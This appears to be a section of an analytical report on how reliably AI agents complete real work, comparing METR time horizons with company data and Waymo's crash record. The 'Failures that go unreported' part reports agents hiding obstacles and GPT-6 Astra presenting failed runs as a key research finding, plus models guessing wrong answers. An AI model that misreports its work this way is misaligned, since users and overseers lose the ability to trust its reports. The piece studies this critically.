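Naam argues that data from real work contradict the impression given by METR's time horizons. Naam uses Epoch AI's index to derive 80% horizons for the models OpenAI and Google used internally. These are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons the companies observed.

Naam also compares both companies with the best model available on September 1, whose 80% horizon would be 26.7 hours by the same method. That is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9.

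OpenAI's published success rates give a rough check on the 12-minute figure. The table uses METR's logistic curve, fitted to each month's two rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 min | 16 min |

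The October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed, which also fits Naam's finding that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. But a curve through two points is sensitive to small changes in the data, especially when it is extended to tasks much shorter than those measured. If agents had finished 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

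The benchmark figure is also uncertain. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a 40-hour work week and its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as with earlier models, the 80% horizon is about 8 hours. That is about 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a ratio of 33 seems reasonable, but the 26.7 hours used to calculate the ratios of 133 and 177 looks too high.

### Why the gap might be smaller than it looks

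Naam responds to three objections: the index may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Error in the index alone can't explain much. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the 50% horizon grew from a little over two hours to about 40, while the index rose by 16 points. At that rate, an error of 5 points would change a horizon by a factor of about 2.4. A factor of 33 would require an error of almost 20 points, the full difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

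Anthropic's lead is harder to check because the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined confidential evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to The Rundown AI, METR put Anthropic's recent progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure measures how fast Anthropic's models improve, not how often they finish an employee's task.

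Anthropic's public models have no obvious lead in real work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored the same on Epoch AI's tasks. Anthropic could still have a large lead with models or methods that it uses only internally.

The objection that some real tasks are impossible is stronger. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to get good results from an idea that doesn't work. No worker could succeed at these tasks, and METR tries to leave them out of its benchmark. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs 94% success on the others to reach 80% overall.

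The table shows the effect on a hypothetical agent whose 50% horizon on possible tasks is 10 hours and whose slope is taken from METR's shared-slope fit.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 h 55 min | 10 h |
| 5% | 1 h 22 min | 8 h 49 min |
| 10% | 50 min | 7 h 40 min |
| 15% | 22 min | 6 h 32 min |
| 18% | 7 min | 5 h 53 min |
| 20% | none | 5 h 27 min |

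A modest share of impossible tasks can therefore greatly shorten the 80% horizon, even though the agent is just as capable. A share of about 19% could explain the entire 33-fold gap. It would also explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown so slowly, because even a better agent would still fail the impossible tasks.

Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less than the 80% horizon, so the 50% horizon helps test whether they explain the gap. If 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents finished about 57% of the possible tasks that take two to four hours and 43% of the possible tasks that take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on possible tasks would then be about four hours, a tenth of the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Impossible tasks may explain much of the gap at 80%, but a large gap remains at 50%.

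Differences in how people estimate task length could explain part of the rest. METR timed newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who know the company's systems. If so, a task that OpenAI labels as two hours might take one of METR's testers six. Correcting for a threefold difference would triple OpenAI's horizons.

The tasks also differ. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* notes that the tasks in METR's main suite needed no visual input and that agents could solve them by editing text through a command line. Some of OpenAI's delegated work may require information from meetings, colleagues or dashboards that an agent can't easily get. This supports Naam's point, since missing context is a real obstacle at work. It also means the gap might close when companies connect agents to more of their systems, even if the models don't improve.

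A ratio between two horizons is also a poor measure of how much ability AI lacks. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's half-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than its two-minute ones, and both companies' 80% horizons fall within that range. If workplace tasks followed the same pattern, a small improvement could raise OpenAI's horizon from 12 minutes to 30. Raising it from 30 minutes to the 6 or 7 hours that Naam's ratio implies would take a much larger improvement.

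Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can finish alone at work. The size of the gap at 80% success is much less certain, because impossible tasks and differing estimates of how long tasks take people could account for most of it. A company could separate these causes by asking experienced employees to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

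### Failures that go unreported

The harm a failure does depends on whether the user notices it. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and fails at 10. If it reports every failure, a person spends 10 hours redoing those tasks. If it presents the failures as successes, someone has to check all 100 results. At 20 minutes per check, that adds about 33 hours, for a total of about 43. If nobody checks, 10 faulty results go into use.

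If the agent reported half of its failures, the user would still have to check the 95 results it presented as successful, and the total would fall only to about 42 hours. The large saving comes when unreported failures are rare enough that the user can safely stop checking.

Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, out of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

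The next table shows what these rates would mean if every model could correctly answer 80 out of 100 questions without guessing. The 80 is invented, so the last two columns show only the effect of guessing.

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 11.8 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 10.0 | 11% |
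| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 2.2 | 3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 0.8 | 1% |

Argon knows 80 answers out of 100 here, and a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate would have to know almost 99 to give as few wrong answers. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank all four models equally or favour those that guess, because some guesses are right.

Agents can also fail to report problems they run into during a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, but other software that runs the models may not include them.

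Epoch AI's October test provides an example of such a failure in research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader without access to the experiment's set-up could easily have believed it. Stopping with an error message would have caused less harm, even though the agent would have done less of the work.

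Unnoticed errors are especially harmful when later work depends on them. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew the three mathematical proofs mentioned earlier because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. Other people could find the mistake because the proofs were public, but an employee who bases a week's work on an agent's unpublished result has only their own checks.

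### How often people fail at the same tasks

An agent that finishes 46% of its tasks may be less unreliable than it seems, because people fail too. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced METR's time horizons, timed experts on the same software tasks they gave the models. These were two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones.

Ord estimates from these data that people succeed on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half and a little over 20% of tasks that take 12 hours (see the section on accumulated errors). METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, gives 78% and 50% at the same lengths. On these tasks, the model was more reliable than a typical individual expert at both lengths.

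METR's test must have made people look less reliable than they are in their jobs, so it does not show that the model is more reliable than an employee. The Weibull curve that fits the human results has an 80% horizon of only about four minutes, yet companies routinely trust programmers with much longer tasks, and most of the work gets done. METR's testers were new to the tasks and, as *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* points out, had as little context as the models. An employee knows the project, can ask a colleague and can usually take another day.

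The same context would help an agent, but probably less than it helps a person. The critique argues that people have an advantage over language models in more complex environments and probably use context to complete their work. If so, people lose one of their main advantages in METR's tests but keep it in the work covered by OpenAI's records. This may be a large part of why agents look better than people on METR's tasks but worse than employees in workplaces.

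METR's handling of failed attempts adds a bias in the opposite direction. As ErnestScribbler notes, METR's human times leave out people who failed, so a time horizon compares all of the model's runs with only the successful human attempts.

People tire, lose concentration and have different strengths, and employers plan for this with reviews, handovers and second opinions. An agent's context fills up, but it doesn't tire, and it can start its hundredth task of the day in the same condition as its first. A fair comparison gives the agent and the employee the same information and the same right to ask questions. OpenAI's 46% doesn't show that agents are less reliable than employees, because it excludes tasks on which someone stepped in. Most employees would also look unreliable if every question to a manager counted as a failure.

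The time needed to check an agent's work also affects how it compares with a person. If an agent finishes a three-hour task half the time, and a person can tell in ten minutes whether it has, the person saves an average of 80 minutes by letting the agent try first. If the check takes two hours, the person loses an average of 30 minutes. An agent can therefore be worth using even if it is less reliable than an employee, and matching the employee's success rate doesn't guarantee that it is.

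### Waymo's safety record

Driverless cars are an example of an AI system doing better than people for a long time without a person checking each decision. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports on the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

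The comparison includes human drivers who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones, so it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a careful professional. It is still the right comparison for a city that wants fewer injuries, because the cars replace trips by ordinary drivers.

There is also far more evidence here than for any general agent. By the 3/n rule from the section on measurement, a type of accident that had never happened in 270 million miles would probably happen less than once every 90 million miles. For agents doing office work, the record on a single kind of task is usually only tens or hundreds of attempts.

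Despite this record, Waymo's cars failed in a new way. On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. The company said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by November 30, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

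The freeway incidents wouldn't have appeared in the statistic on injury crashes, since nobody was injured. A system can have a very good average and still handle a situation badly, particularly if that situation is rare in the data. The cars also share their software, so several can make the same mistake at the same place, while human drivers' lapses are mostly unrelated. But once the company finds a fix, it can apply it to every car.

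Waymo could also stop the failures by taking its cars off freeways. It was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets on November 18. The developer of a general model has no simple boundary like this, because users bring tasks that nobody tested, and a request to summarise a contract can turn into legal advice two messages later. A company that deploys a model can create a boundary by restricting the model to certain requests and tools, but then it needs a reliability record for those specific requests.

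A Waymo ride is also a short task, and a mistake on one ride doesn't usually affect the next, whereas an agent's error in a week-long project can spoil all the work that follows. Crashes are hard to overlook, so Waymo and its regulators can count failures, but someone who receives a plausible report from an agent may never learn that it was wrong.
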